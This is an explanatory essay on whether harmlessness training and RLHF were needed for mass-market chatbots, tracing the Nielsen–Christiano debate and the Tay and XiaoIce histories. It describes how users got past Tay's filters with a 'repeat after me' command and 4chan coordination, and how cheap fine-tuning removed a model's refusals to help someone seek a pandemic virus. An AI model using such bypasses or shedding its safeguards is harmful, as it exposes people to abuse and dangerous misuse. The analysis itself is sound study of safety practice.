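# Was harmlessness training a precondition for mass-market chatbots?

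## Harmlessness training and the claim made for it

Harmlessness training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests and avoid toxic replies. Some writers hold that no chatbot could have reached a mass market without it. On this view, OpenAI would otherwise have withdrawn ChatGPT soon after releasing it in November 2022, as Microsoft did in 2016 with Tay, a Twitter chatbot, because it was posting racist and sexist messages.

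Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, has made the claim twice. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) wrote that if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, AI would still be "getting minor mentions on page ...". Nielsen compared this kind of training to the systems that control when a nuclear bomb goes off. Nobody would build bombs that exploded at random, so the controls are part of why bombs exist. Nielsen was warning that safety work had hastened the arrival of far more dangerous systems by making chatbots attractive to customers, investors and governments. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) wrote that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) had made ChatGPT far more polite than earlier chatbots and had played a crucial role in its launch. Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar, in *Model alignment protects against accidental harms,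 not intentional ones*, think much of the worry about badly behaved models is misguided, but they also call RLHF essential to the commercial success of chatbots.

RLHF, however, is a method that can serve several ends, and harmlessness is only one of them.

### From base model to chatbot

Every chatbot of this kind starts as a base model, a language model trained only to predict the next word or piece of a word in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. This training gives it a great deal of knowledge but does not teach it to answer requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI's base model GPT-3, when asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, responded with three more requests for stories. That is a sensible guess at what might come next on a web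 page, but it is no use to someone who wanted a story.

Supervised fine-tuning, the usual first remedy, trains the model further to imitate example replies that people have written or chosen. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts with example answers for this stage of turning GPT-3 into InstructGPT. For ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's launch post (2022), trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant.

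Examples show the model what a good reply looks like, but not how much better one acceptable reply is than another, or what to avoid. RLHF supplies that information from people's judgements, which are easier to collect than well-written answers. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes RLHF as three connected processes.

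1. **People compare replies.** The model writes several replies to one prompt and a person ranks them. Workers on InstructGPT ranked between four and nine replies at a time. Nine ranked replies give 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser.
2. **A reward model learns their preferences.** This is a second model, which reads a prompt and a reply and puts out a single number. For each pair, training reduces the quantity −log σ(*r*_w − *r*_l), where *r*_w is the score of the winning reply, *r*_l the score of the losing one, and σ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the winner scores 2 and the loser 0.5, the reward model in effect gives the person's choice an 82% chance, and the penalty is small (0.20). With the scores the other way round the penalty is 1.70, and training shifts the scores to bring it down.
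3. **The chatbot trains to score well.** It answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model is only a rough copy of human judgement, and a chatbot that chases its scores without limit will find answers that score well and read badly. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty, β log(π/π_SFT), which grows as the chatbot's probability for an answer (π) rises above that of its supervised version (π_SFT). The number β sets how strongly the penalty holds the chatbot back.

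Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a message mocking a colleague's accent. One reply supplies a funny message. The other declines and offers to help the user raise whatever has gone wrong at work. A person asked to pick the more helpful reply will probably choose the message, while a person asked to pick the less harmful one will choose the refusal. The training that follows is the same in both cases, but the two sets of choices produce chatbots that behave in opposite ways.

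### Toxicity, helpfulness and filters

Toxicity here means insulting, hateful, sexual or threatening content, and researchers usually measure it with an automatic classifier. A base model produces it because the text it learned from contains it. For *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues cut about 100,000 sentences from web pages in half and had five base models continue each first half 25 times, by up to 20 words or word pieces. They scored the results with Perspective API, a commercial classifier that estimates the probability that a text is rude or disrespectful. At least one of GPT-3's 25 continuations was toxic for 87% of the toxic half-sentences and 50% of the innocuous ones. Some of the worst openings contained nothing more than an opening quotation mark or a phrase such as "full of".

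Gehman and colleagues also examined the web text used to train GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, and found a significant amount of offensive material, including news articles that had circulated in banned internet communities. Toxicity depended on the prompt as well as the training text. With no prompt, a model steered towards the style of Wikipedia was clearly less toxic than the others, but it was nearly as toxic as they were when given half a sentence to continue. These figures need some care because one toxic continuation in 25 tries measures the worst case and is a poor guide to the average reply, and classifiers of this kind overrate the toxicity of text that merely mentions a minority.

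Harmlessness training is any training, by RLHF or otherwise, that aims to make a model refuse harmful requests and avoid toxic replies. Helpfulness training aims to make it understand and carry out what the user asks. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic collected separate data for each. For helpfulness, paid workers asked the model for advice or help with a task and picked the better of two replies. For harmlessness, the workers tried to provoke the model, for instance by asking for help planning a bank robbery, and marked the *more* harmful reply so that training could steer away from it. The first round of collection yielded 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons.

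Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. A reward model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance at predicting people's choices on the other, because refusing a request is nearly always safe but rarely helpful. Too much weight on safety produces over-refusals, where a chatbot declines harmless requests. Mixing the two kinds of training data largely solved the problem, and larger models handled the mixture better. Chatbots trained only for helpfulness remained far easier to provoke into harmful replies.

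InstructGPT shows what helpfulness training does more or less by itself. Bai and colleagues write that it had no harmlessness training, which is slightly too strong, because OpenAI chose its workers partly for their ability to spot harmful output and asked them to consider harm. But Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first when it conflicted with harmlessness during training, and they left refusals to later work. InstructGPT learned to follow instructions, including harmful ones. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but had no such advantage without that instruction, and was much more toxic than GPT-3 when told to be toxic.

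Unlike harmlessness training, a moderation filter is a separate program that blocks bad inputs or outputs without changing the model. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to decline inappropriate requests but admitted that it would sometimes comply anyway. The company also used its Moderation API to warn about or block some kinds of unsafe content, and expected this filter to miss some unsafe content and flag some safe content. Because ChatGPT had both trained refusals and a filter from the start, its success alone can't show which of them mattered.

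### The four steps

The claim is true only if four statements all hold.

1. An unrestrained chatbot would have offended visibly and often.
2. This would have prevented the release or ended it.
3. No substitute for harmlessness training would have sufficed.
4. The benefit came from harmlessness and not from helpfulness.

Toxicity measurements are relevant to step 1, but Gehman and colleagues measured base models finishing sentences, and no company was likely to sell a base model to the public as a chatbot. Experiments on chatbots trained only for helpfulness are better evidence, as are the records of chatbots released with weak restraints. The word "visibly" adds a condition that no laboratory test can settle. Tay posted on a public network, but ChatGPT answers each user privately, so an ugly reply from it does damage only if somebody publishes it.

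Step 2 is a claim about companies and the people they answer to. The evidence is historical: what happened to earlier chatbots after they offended people, what companies wrote and said when they decided to release or hold back a chatbot, and what app stores, business customers, courts and governments demanded. Companies clearly wanted to avoid scandal. Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that OpenAI put a lot of effort into getting a chatbot that journalists couldn't trick into saying "I love racism". The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* makes a similar point, that OpenAI and Anthropic are both building products that carry liability and have to sell. But a company that wants to avoid a scandal may still be able to survive one, and each chatbot that stayed online after causing a scandal weakens this step.

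In step 3, a substitute is another way to restrain a chatbot, such as a filter, written instructions or selected training data. Experiments can test these directly. Gehman and colleagues tried several on GPT-2. Given 25 tries per opening, the unmodified model produced at least one toxic continuation for 48% of innocuous openings. Banning a list of swearwords and slurs lowered this only to 43%, while further training on non-toxic text lowered it to 23%. A method that adjusted the model's internal state as it wrote reached 17%, but with only ten tries per opening, and it took 14 seconds per output compared with 0.2 for plain GPT-2. None of these methods eliminated toxic output, but GPT-2 was a small model, and a list of banned words is a poor stand-in for a modern moderation filter.

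In the comments under Paul Christiano's 2023 essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one participant argued that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if it had been trained by supervised learning on good dialogues. If that is right, RLHF was not a precondition for mass-market chatbots. But supervised training on dialogues that include polite refusals is itself harmlessness training, so harmlessness training could still have been a precondition.

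Praise for RLHF is hard to use as evidence for step 4. The workers who judged InstructGPT preferred its outputs to those of GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and they preferred even a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. InstructGPT won these comparisons before OpenAI had tried to teach it refusals. Bai and colleagues expected models trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness to be more "user-friendly and deployable" than base models, but being user-friendly comes mostly from helpfulness, while being deployable may owe more to harmlessness. To separate the two effects, an experiment has to change one kind of training and hold the other fixed. Studies of users can also show what people look for in a chatbot and whether refusals attract them or drive them away. Step 4 requires that a chatbot with helpfulness training alone would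 have failed where ChatGPT succeeded. Helpfulness training could still have mattered, since a mass market may well have needed both.

### Three strengths of the claim

The strongest form of the claim is that no mass-market chatbot would have existed without harmlessness training. Nielsen's comparison with the bomb suggests this version. A single popular chatbot without such training would refute it, but one that became popular after 2022 would be a doubtful counterexample, because it may have depended on a market that a well-behaved product had already opened.

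A narrower version of the claim covers only companies with a reputation to protect. Alexander's remark about journalists fits this version. The success of a small firm with little to lose does not count against it, and most of the relevant evidence is about what large companies feared and how they acted. But it isn't clear which companies this version covers. OpenAI had much less to lose in 2022 than Microsoft or Google, so someone who believes that only the giants were constrained still has to explain ChatGPT.

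The weakest version is that mass-market chatbots would only have come later. It needs only weaker forms of steps 2 and 3, in which a scandal would have delayed the release and a substitute would have taken longer to build. Nielsen's line about page 19 dates from less than ten months after ChatGPT's launch, so taken literally, it implies only a delay of that length. The relevant evidence is about timing, such as what competitors had ready and how quickly a company could have repaired an offensive chatbot. Computing power was not much of an obstacle. Ouyang and colleagues report that the RLHF stage of their largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a thousand trillion operations per second), compared with 3,640 for training GPT-3.

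Harmlessness training could also have been a precondition for mass-market chatbots even if the safety researchers who pioneered it only made it available sooner. Nielsen describes work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, as "market-supplied safety", meaning safety that companies pay for because their products need it. If chatbots could not sell without harmlessness training, companies had a strong reason to develop it themselves.

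## The argument among alignment researchers

Alignment researchers have argued about this claim since early 2023, largely because of what it would mean for their own work. If harmlessness training opened the consumer market, people who developed it to make AI safer also helped start a race for more powerful systems. Nielsen thinks they did. Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work on RLHF at OpenAI, thinks its effect on that race was small.

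### Nielsen's case

Nielsen wrote in 2023 that users could easily make Tay produce terrible things, and that they could still do so with ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude but had to work harder. Nielsen credits alignment work, which gave the later chatbots fairly stable guardrails. Because this also made them easier to sell, Nielsen concludes that most concrete alignment work is also capabilities work, and that safety researchers who treat the two as separate are making a mistake.

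The comparison with nuclear bombs supports only part of the claim. The system that controls when a bomb goes off is separate from the explosive, so its closest counterpart in a chatbot is a moderation filter, which leaves the model unchanged. The comparison is a reason to think that nobody will deploy a dangerous device without some kind of control, but not that the control had to be harmlessness training. It also depends on a software company finding random insults about as unacceptable as an army would find random explosions, which is the point in dispute.

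In the 2025 essay and its postscript, Nielsen expanded the remark about Tay into a general account of how markets supply safety. RLHF kept ChatGPT roughly in line with what consumers, governments and the media wanted, and Nielsen expects later techniques to do the same for more capable systems. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) added that markets supply safety well when a failure harms consumers immediately and visibly, and badly when the harm arrives decades later, as with asbestos, or falls on other people, as with air pollution. Nielsen's main example of success is aviation, where deaths per passenger fell by a factor of roughly 50 in 50 years. A chatbot that posts racist messages under its maker's name seems to meet the conditions too, since the damage is quick and everyone knows whose product it is.

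On this account, Tay's failure was market feedback. Nielsen writes that it helped push OpenAI and Anthropic to develop RLHF and Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method for having a model criticise and revise its own replies according to written principles. The dates only partly fit, because Christiano first wrote about training AI on human evaluations in 2015, the year before Tay. His account of the work at OpenAI also gives quite different motives. Tay may well have influenced later decisions to put RLHF into products, but Nielsen offers no evidence from inside either company.

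Nielsen's aviation example shows how easily this kind of story can pair a famous failure with a famous remedy and get the connection wrong. Nielsen originally blamed the crashes of the Comet, the first commercial jet, on its square windows, until a reader pointed out that this was a myth. The example still holds in a weaker form, because the manufacturer did strengthen the cabin after the accidents.

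Nielsen also allows for one partial exception, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, which uses RLHF and filters but with different settings, perhaps to attract users who think of themselves as edgier. If so, the market demands different amounts of harmlessness from different companies, which fits the narrower version of the claim better than the strongest one.

### What separated ChatGPT from GPT-3

Christiano published *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* on 25 January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT's launch. The essay answers several criticisms of RLHF research, including the charge that it made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous capabilities closer. Christiano replied that RLHF was not yet very important to anyone's profits. He argued that imitation (supervised fine-tuning) worked nearly as well, and that cruder techniques could do a lot to fix the obvious problems. He expected RLHF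 to become more important with time, but also thought it would become more certain that somebody else would have developed it.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, where *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* appeared, found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success. In the comments, he wrote that RLHF was "approximately the only difference" between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano thought other differences were much more important. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to the public as an assistant and had made it much easier to reach than GPT-3, which it had offered mainly to software developers. Most people had not noticed how far language models had come, so the discovery spread quickly. The underlying model had also improved considerably between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, on which OpenAI built ChatGPT.

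Another commenter gave nearly all the credit to the free and convenient chat interface, and guessed that a chatbot made from imitation, clever prompts and assorted hacks would have excited journalists and investors just as much. There is some support for this, since developers could already use instruction-following versions of GPT-3.5 before ChatGPT came out, and these had not become popular in the same way.

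Other participants remembered a real difference in quality. One had run several small Turing tests on text-davinci-002, an earlier OpenAI model, and found the results unimpressive, but felt on the day of ChatGPT's release that it was much better at dialogue. Another thought its main advantage was keeping track of longer conversations, and doubted that RLHF was responsible. These are casual impressions from a few enthusiasts, but none of them praised ChatGPT for being less offensive. If their impressions are evidence at all, they support the importance of helpfulness and weaken step 4.

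Christiano's best evidence about RLHF itself was a comparison between text-davinci-002 and its successor, text-davinci-003. According to other commenters on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, OpenAI trained the older model to imitate outputs that human reviewers rated highly, and the newer one by reinforcement learning against a reward model. The comparisons Christiano had seen suggested that the newer model was a real but modest improvement.

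The comparison is limited because OpenAI may have changed other parts of the training at the same time, including the data. The older model also already depended on human judgement, since it imitated outputs that people had picked. A small gap between the two models is therefore evidence about how much reinforcement learning adds once people have chosen good examples, but not about how the public would have received a chatbot that had not been trained to behave well.

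Habryka thought the real disagreement was about control. Habryka argued that training a chatbot purely by imitation would have required many good dialogues, which are painful to produce. Habryka also thought OpenAI would have found the resulting chatbot harder to steer in detail, and in particular harder to stop from saying controversial things, "which had been the biggest problem with previous chat bot attempts".

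Christiano disagreed. He thought that training on written examples gave finer control than RLHF, although the resulting model was worse, and he bet that OpenAI had also used such examples for ChatGPT, which OpenAI's launch post confirms. He thought the biggest problem with earlier chatbots was that their underlying models were far weaker than GPT-3.5.

The two explanations of why earlier chatbots failed are compatible. A company gives up little by withdrawing a weak chatbot after a scandal, but a useful one may be worth defending. If so, offensive output could have led to Tay's withdrawal without leading to ChatGPT's, and Christiano's reply is a serious objection to step 2, the claim that offensive output would have prevented or ended the release.

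The reply is much less effective against step 1, the claim that an unrestrained chatbot would have offended visibly and often. Making a model more capable does not necessarily make it more polite. InstructGPT followed instructions better than GPT-3 did, including instructions to be toxic.

Christiano's position was also too narrow to refute Nielsen's claim. He wrote that imitation and cruder techniques could have fixed the obvious problems, which suggests there were problems to fix. Training a chatbot to imitate polite refusals is a form of harmlessness training, so someone could accept everything Christiano said about RLHF and still believe ChatGPT needed harmlessness training to succeed.

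### Rare failures and hostile users

One commenter suggested, in what they called a "pretty uninformed" guess, that RLHF might be only slightly better than supervised fine-tuning at producing good replies but considerably better at avoiding bad ones. Companies might then care about RLHF a great deal, since they decide whether to release a product largely by how reliably they can stop it from doing things they don't want. Another participant answered that this depends on the use, because someone who asks ChatGPT for five answers and keeps the best one hardly cares how bad the worst one is. The company is still responsible for all five answers, however.

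The pseudonymous writer Gwern made a more precise version of the argument in the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. By mid-February 2023 the discussion had turned to Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which was behaving much worse than ChatGPT. Habryka believed, based on a guess by Gwern, that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Gwern pointed out that benchmarks mostly consist of ordinary tasks not designed to provoke the model. Two models with nearly the same accuracy might still earn very different amounts of money once users of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for organised mischief, gained access to them. Average scores are therefore a poor guide to the losses that hostile users can cause by seeking out a model's worst behaviour.

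An example with invented figures shows how this can happen. Suppose two chatbots each answer 10 million prompts in a month, including 100,000 hostile attempts to get something offensive. Chatbot A gives an offensive answer to 1% of the hostile attempts and chatbot B to 0.01%, and neither offends anyone otherwise.

| Invented figures | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on hostile attempts | 1% | 0.01% |
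| Offensive replies in the month | 1,000 | 10 |
| Inoffensive replies, as a share of all 10 million | 99.99% | 99.9999% |
| Chance that a reporter making 50 hostile attempts gets at least one offensive reply | about 40% | about 0.5% |
| Chance of at least one offensive reply in the month | almost 100% | almost 100% |

A tester who drew 1,000 prompts at random from the month's traffic would expect 0.1 offensive replies from chatbot A and 0.001 from chatbot B. The tester would most likely see none from either and rate them equally good. Over the whole month, the company would see 1,000 incidents from chatbot A and ten from chatbot B. If every incident does the company some harm, such as forcing an apology or worrying a business customer, chatbot A does a hundred times as much. A reporter who spent an afternoon trying would have a decent chance of getting a story out of chatbot A and very little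 chance of getting one out of chatbot B.

This reasoning fails if a single screenshot is enough to ruin the product. Chatbot B still produces ten offensive replies, and the people who obtained them probably hoped to publish them. With a failure rate *p* and *N* independent attempts, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. To bring this below 10% over 100,000 attempts, the company would need a failure rate of about one in a million, a hundredth of chatbot B's.

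Hostile users share whatever works, so their attempts are not independent. Ten successes that reveal a reliable trick could become thousands by the next day. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist, describes the same weakness in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* when discussing much more serious misuse. An attacker has to get past a model's refusals only once, but has to escape detection on every attempt. Barak therefore puts more weight on detecting and investigating misuse than on refusing requests. A chatbot company that wanted to avoid scandal could similarly find and suspend abusive accounts without changing the model.

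OpenAI kept ChatGPT online even though users who worked at it could make it misbehave, as the company had expected. A single screenshot therefore does not seem to have been enough to make the company withdraw it. The damage must depend on more than whether a failure ever occurs, perhaps on how often it happens, how bad it is or how hard the user had to push. Gwern's argument could still be right, but companies can tolerate some offence, and nobody in the discussion knew how much.

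Nobody showed that RLHF lowers the failure rate by close to a factor of a hundred, or that only RLHF could. In the invented example, a filter that caught 99% of chatbot A's offensive replies would do just as well as chatbot B. Gwern's point is a good reason to distrust average scores as evidence that harmlessness training was unimportant, but it doesn't establish whether a substitute would have sufficed.

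Habryka treated Bing as a natural test and predicted that Microsoft would have to use RLHF to fix it. Another commenter suspected Microsoft had simply done the training badly, because Bing repeated itself in ways that even text-davinci-002 did not.

### Would product teams have done the same work?

Christiano barely mentions products in his account of the early work. He believed in 2015, and still did in 2023, that the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to have people judge its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, then train it to act in ways they would judge well. He also expected simple versions of this to run into trouble, because people are bad at foreseeing consequences and a capable system might behave well until it could do irreversible harm.

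Most machine learning researchers Christiano spoke to before 2017 objected that human judgements cost too much to train on. While they believed this, they had no interest in the deeper difficulties. RLHF was meant to remove that objection and so encourage people to work on what came next. It was also a technical foundation for more ambitious schemes, such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge.

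The work moved towards products gradually. Christiano joined OpenAI full-time in 2017 and considered a first version with simulated feedback, but his manager Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, persuaded him to use real people. A language-model prototype later that year did not look promising enough to expand. Geoffrey Irving, who wanted to start with RLHF and then work on debate, built a larger team in 2018 that finished its first language project in 2019. After a second paper made the method look ready for practical use, some of the team began applying it to OpenAI's products, which led to InstructGPT.

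For its first few years, RLHF was not market-supplied safety in Nielsen's sense. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano wrote that his team was working on RLHF before it had much commercial importance, and that others would have done it when it did. His main example was John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who had turned to language models after GPT-3's success and whose team, Christiano believed, had built ChatGPT. Christiano thought Schulman would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good without help from the safety researchers.

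Habryka thought Schulman was a poor example because Schulman also cared about safety, and might have dropped RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it was removing an obstacle to commercial use. Christiano doubted that Schulman would have dropped it, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

Habryka thought an RLHF team at a company with no links to Christiano would be better evidence, but could think only of Anthropic, which employed many of the same people. The test is reasonable, but its result is ambiguous. Other companies may have had no RLHF team because they would never have thought of RLHF, or because they had no chatbot that needed it yet.

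For about two years before ChatGPT, Habryka had also been telling people that RLHF was removing a commercial bottleneck. Habryka recalled, with some doubt about the details, Christiano replying that if this were so, researchers who cared mainly about capabilities would already be working on it. ChatGPT's success supports Habryka's forecast only to the extent that RLHF was responsible for that success, which was the point in dispute.

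Another commenter concluded from Christiano's position that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, developing it for safety had made no difference. Christiano answered that doing something sooner, or differently, matters a lot and is the main effect anyone has in most of science and engineering. His answer is sound, but it applies to harms as much as to benefits, because if RLHF arrived early enough to help safety research, it also arrived early enough to help ChatGPT.

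In response to readers including Habryka and Nielsen, Christiano later added a footnote to the essay with what he called wild guesses about the effect of his own work. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had perhaps sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during that period and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. He also repeated that people overestimate the practical effect of RLHF compared with the training methods that would have replaced it. Because his guesses cover only one person's contribution, they can't be used to estimate how much later mass-market chatbots would have arrived without harmlessness training.

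Nielsen advises people who care about safety to leave alone the work that the market will supply, because others will always be willing to do what investors want. Nielsen had also written that Christiano's work would considerably hasten dangerous systems. But if others were always ready to supply harmlessness training, Christiano's work can't have hastened those systems by much. Both claims can be true only if the market would have developed harmlessness training slowly without Christiano.

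There is some reason to expect markets to respond slowly. In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, Barak treats safety and alignment as capabilities that people will pay more for as they use AI in riskier settings, but warns that markets and institutions take time to adapt. He draws a less comforting lesson than Nielsen does from commercial aviation, which became extremely safe but needed 50 years to cut deaths per kilometre travelled by a factor of roughly a hundred. Chatbots would probably have taken much less time, because an AI company can retrain a model much faster than an airline can replace its aircraft, and a scandal like Tay's produces feedback within a day. Still, even a delay of a year or two would be enough to support the weakest version of the claim.

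### Was it bad to make deployment possible?

Researchers who agree that harmlessness training opened the market can still disagree about whether to regret it. Christiano thought that RLHF made AI more useful without adding much to the abilities that could make it dangerous, so any harm came indirectly, from attracting investment and attention. He compared trying to keep AI less useful to lobbying against improvements to the tax code in the hope that painful taxes will turn the public against new ones.

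He also argued that holding RLHF back would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, making progress faster and more abrupt once they recognized what it could do. He expected most of the valuable safety research to happen shortly before systems become dangerous, when researchers can study the problems directly. Faster progress at that stage could leave less time for this research.

Christiano wrote under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that ChatGPT had such an impact because people's ideas about language models were so far behind the reality, and that the gap would have closed eventually, probably when GPT-4 came out. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so on this view the public would have caught up less than four months later than it did. But OpenAI had also trained GPT-4 to refuse harmful requests. The comparison therefore suggests that ChatGPT's launch was not necessary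 for the public to catch up, but leaves open whether harmlessness training was.

Habryka was more worried about who would join the race. He thought a contest between Google and Microsoft would bring in large companies that were less careful than the existing AI laboratories and whose lobbying power would make regulation harder. Another participant thought regulation could become easier, because large companies often welcome rules that burden their smaller rivals, and startling new products might increase public support for it. Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to a total AI investment of $200–500 billion. Christiano accepted that estimate once he knew how broadly Habryka was counting, but he thought the release had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, while Habryka thought eight to sixteen.

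In 2023 Nielsen was torn over whether people who take the danger seriously should work on real systems. Nielsen argued that researchers who do this work learn fastest and have the best chance of making the systems safe, but also speed up their deployment, while those who stay away give up most of that chance. By June 2025 Nielsen had largely settled the question, recommending work on governance, on slowing AI down and on new institutions over most alignment research. Nielsen proposed judging a piece of work by whether it makes AI companies more powerful or builds up the rest of society.

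In 2026 Nielsen called Christiano's essay "thoughtful but unconvincing", but added no new evidence about ChatGPT's launch. The newer argument is about how easily harmlessness training can be undone after a model is released. Nielsen cites a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, which spent a few hundred dollars on further training to make a freely available language model much more helpful to someone trying to obtain a pandemic virus. If harmlessness training is that cheap to undo, the training that makes a model acceptable to the public may do little to stop a determined person from misusing it.

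## Case histories from Tay to Galactica

Nielsen's argument depends on a contrast between Tay and ChatGPT, so it matters why Tay failed. The usual account, that Tay learned racism from Twitter in a day, is partly doubtful, and ChatGPT shares only some of the features that caused Tay's problems.

### Tay

Microsoft released Tay on 23 March 2016 on Twitter and the messaging services Kik and GroupMe to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. Tay had the persona of a cheeky young woman who told jokes, played games and commented on users' selfies. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) reports that Microsoft based Tay on XiaoIce, its successful Chinese chatbot. Both programs stored earlier conversations, searched them for similar situations and ranked possible answers. According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), Tay's training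 material was anonymised public data plus some lines by professional comedians, and Microsoft planned for Tay to learn more language from its users.

Tay did have restraints. In Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, wrote that the company had built in a lot of filtering, run studies with varied groups of users and stress-tested Tay under many conditions. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* cites sources at the company who said Tay had filters for vulgarity. The article also shows a user trying to get an anti-Semitic remark out of Tay, which declined to comment on such matters. The user then typed "repeat after me", and Tay repeated the user's words.

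The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) reconstructed the day from tweets and 4chan posts. A thread about Tay opened on 4chan at 11 a.m., and for several hours people tried to provoke Tay more or less at random, getting some laughs but not corrupting it. At about 4:50 p.m. a Twitter user stumbled on the "repeat after me" command. Five minutes later somebody posted instructions on 4chan.

Microsoft took Tay offline about 16 hours after launch. Counts of the tweets it had posted by then range from 93,000 to 96,000, or roughly 100 a minute. Tay reappeared a week later, and Microsoft quickly took it down again. Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)* attributes the second appearance to an accident during testing, in which case it was not a fair trial of any repairs.

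Lee apologized two days after the launch. He blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability in Tay, took full responsibility for a "critical oversight", and promised to bring Tay back only when Microsoft could better anticipate malicious intent. He did not say what the oversight was, as Vanian (2016) noted in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*.

### Repetition, learning and publicity

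The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) searched Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest repeated what users had told it to say. People also exploited a game in which Tay circled a face in a photograph and captioned it, by sending it pictures of Hitler. The blog Exploring Possibility Space guessed that "repeat after me" was a fixed rule left over from development, which proper testing would have caught, though the blogger had not seen Tay's code. If that is right, Microsoft could have fixed most of the problem by deleting the rule. Harmlessness training might not have helped at all, because a rule like this bypasses whatever the model has learned.

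It is much less clear that Tay learned from its users. BuzzFeed News and IEEE Spectrum both report that it absorbed hateful language and then produced it unprompted. The standard example is Tay's answer when somebody asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist: "Ricky Gervais learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, the inventor of atheism." The blog Exploring Possibility Space at first agreed that text from the "repeat after me" game had entered Tay's vocabulary, but withdrew the claim after searching for later uses of that text and finding none. It attributed the Gervais answer to a clumsy recombination of material Tay already had.

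Smerity, another sceptic, argued in *TayAndYou* that Tay was toxic before its launch and may not have learned anything afterwards. Smerity showed that one admired reply was an exact copy of a month-old tweet, and thought most of the notorious replies were near-copies too. We would expect such copying if Tay, like XiaoIce, looked up old replies. Smerity's account is also some evidence for step 1, the claim that an unrestrained chatbot would have offended visibly and often, because it locates the problem in the training data.

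A reporter also got an offensive reply from Tay without using a special command or being part of a campaign. In MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016), the reporter describes teasing Tay about its taste in pop music and getting back a remark about Taylor Swift and rape. But this is one reply out of more than 90,000, and IEEE Spectrum calls the share of abusive tweets troubling without giving a figure.

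Publicity made all of this worse. Tay posted publicly under Microsoft's name, and its insults could reach people who had never spoken to it. Zoë Quinn, a game developer and frequent target of online harassment, shared a screenshot of Tay using expletives about Quinn. Tay posted 100 tweets a minute, too many for anyone to check before they went out. Users could also see which tricks had worked on Tay and copy them.

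ChatGPT differs from Tay in most of these respects. It replies in private, and the model did not change as people talked to it, so a crowd could not have corrupted it for everyone else in an afternoon. OpenAI could, however, use conversations to train later versions. The main similarity is that both were trained on text containing a lot of abuse. Harmlessness training addresses this part of Tay's failure, for which the evidence is a handful of examples.

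The fixes people suggested for Tay in 2016 were also much simpler than harmlessness training. MIT Technology Review quotes the technology analyst Azeem Azhar, who thought Microsoft should have blocked words such as "Holocaust" and "genocide", given Tay a stock reply for them, and stopped it from repeating comments. Microsoft tried versions of this approach before and after Tay.

### XiaoIce

Microsoft launched XiaoIce in China in May 2014. Lee said in his apology that some 40 million people were using it by 2016, but this figure is uncertain. Vanian reported that XiaoIce had 40 million followers on the social network Weibo and chatted with 15 million of them, while Neff and Nagy give 20 million registered users. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) claims 660 million "active users" in five countries, but explains that these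 are subscribers. The company had collected more than 30 billion pairs of messages and replies by May 2018, which is better evidence of heavy use. XiaoIce was a mass product on any of these counts.

Its designers, whose account this is, controlled it mainly by controlling what it could choose from. XiaoIce collected candidate replies from three places:

- up to 400 from a database of past exchanges, first between people online and later between XiaoIce and its users
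- up to 20 from a neural network trained on that database, which wrote new replies
- up to 400 from a store of sentences taken from public lectures and news articles.

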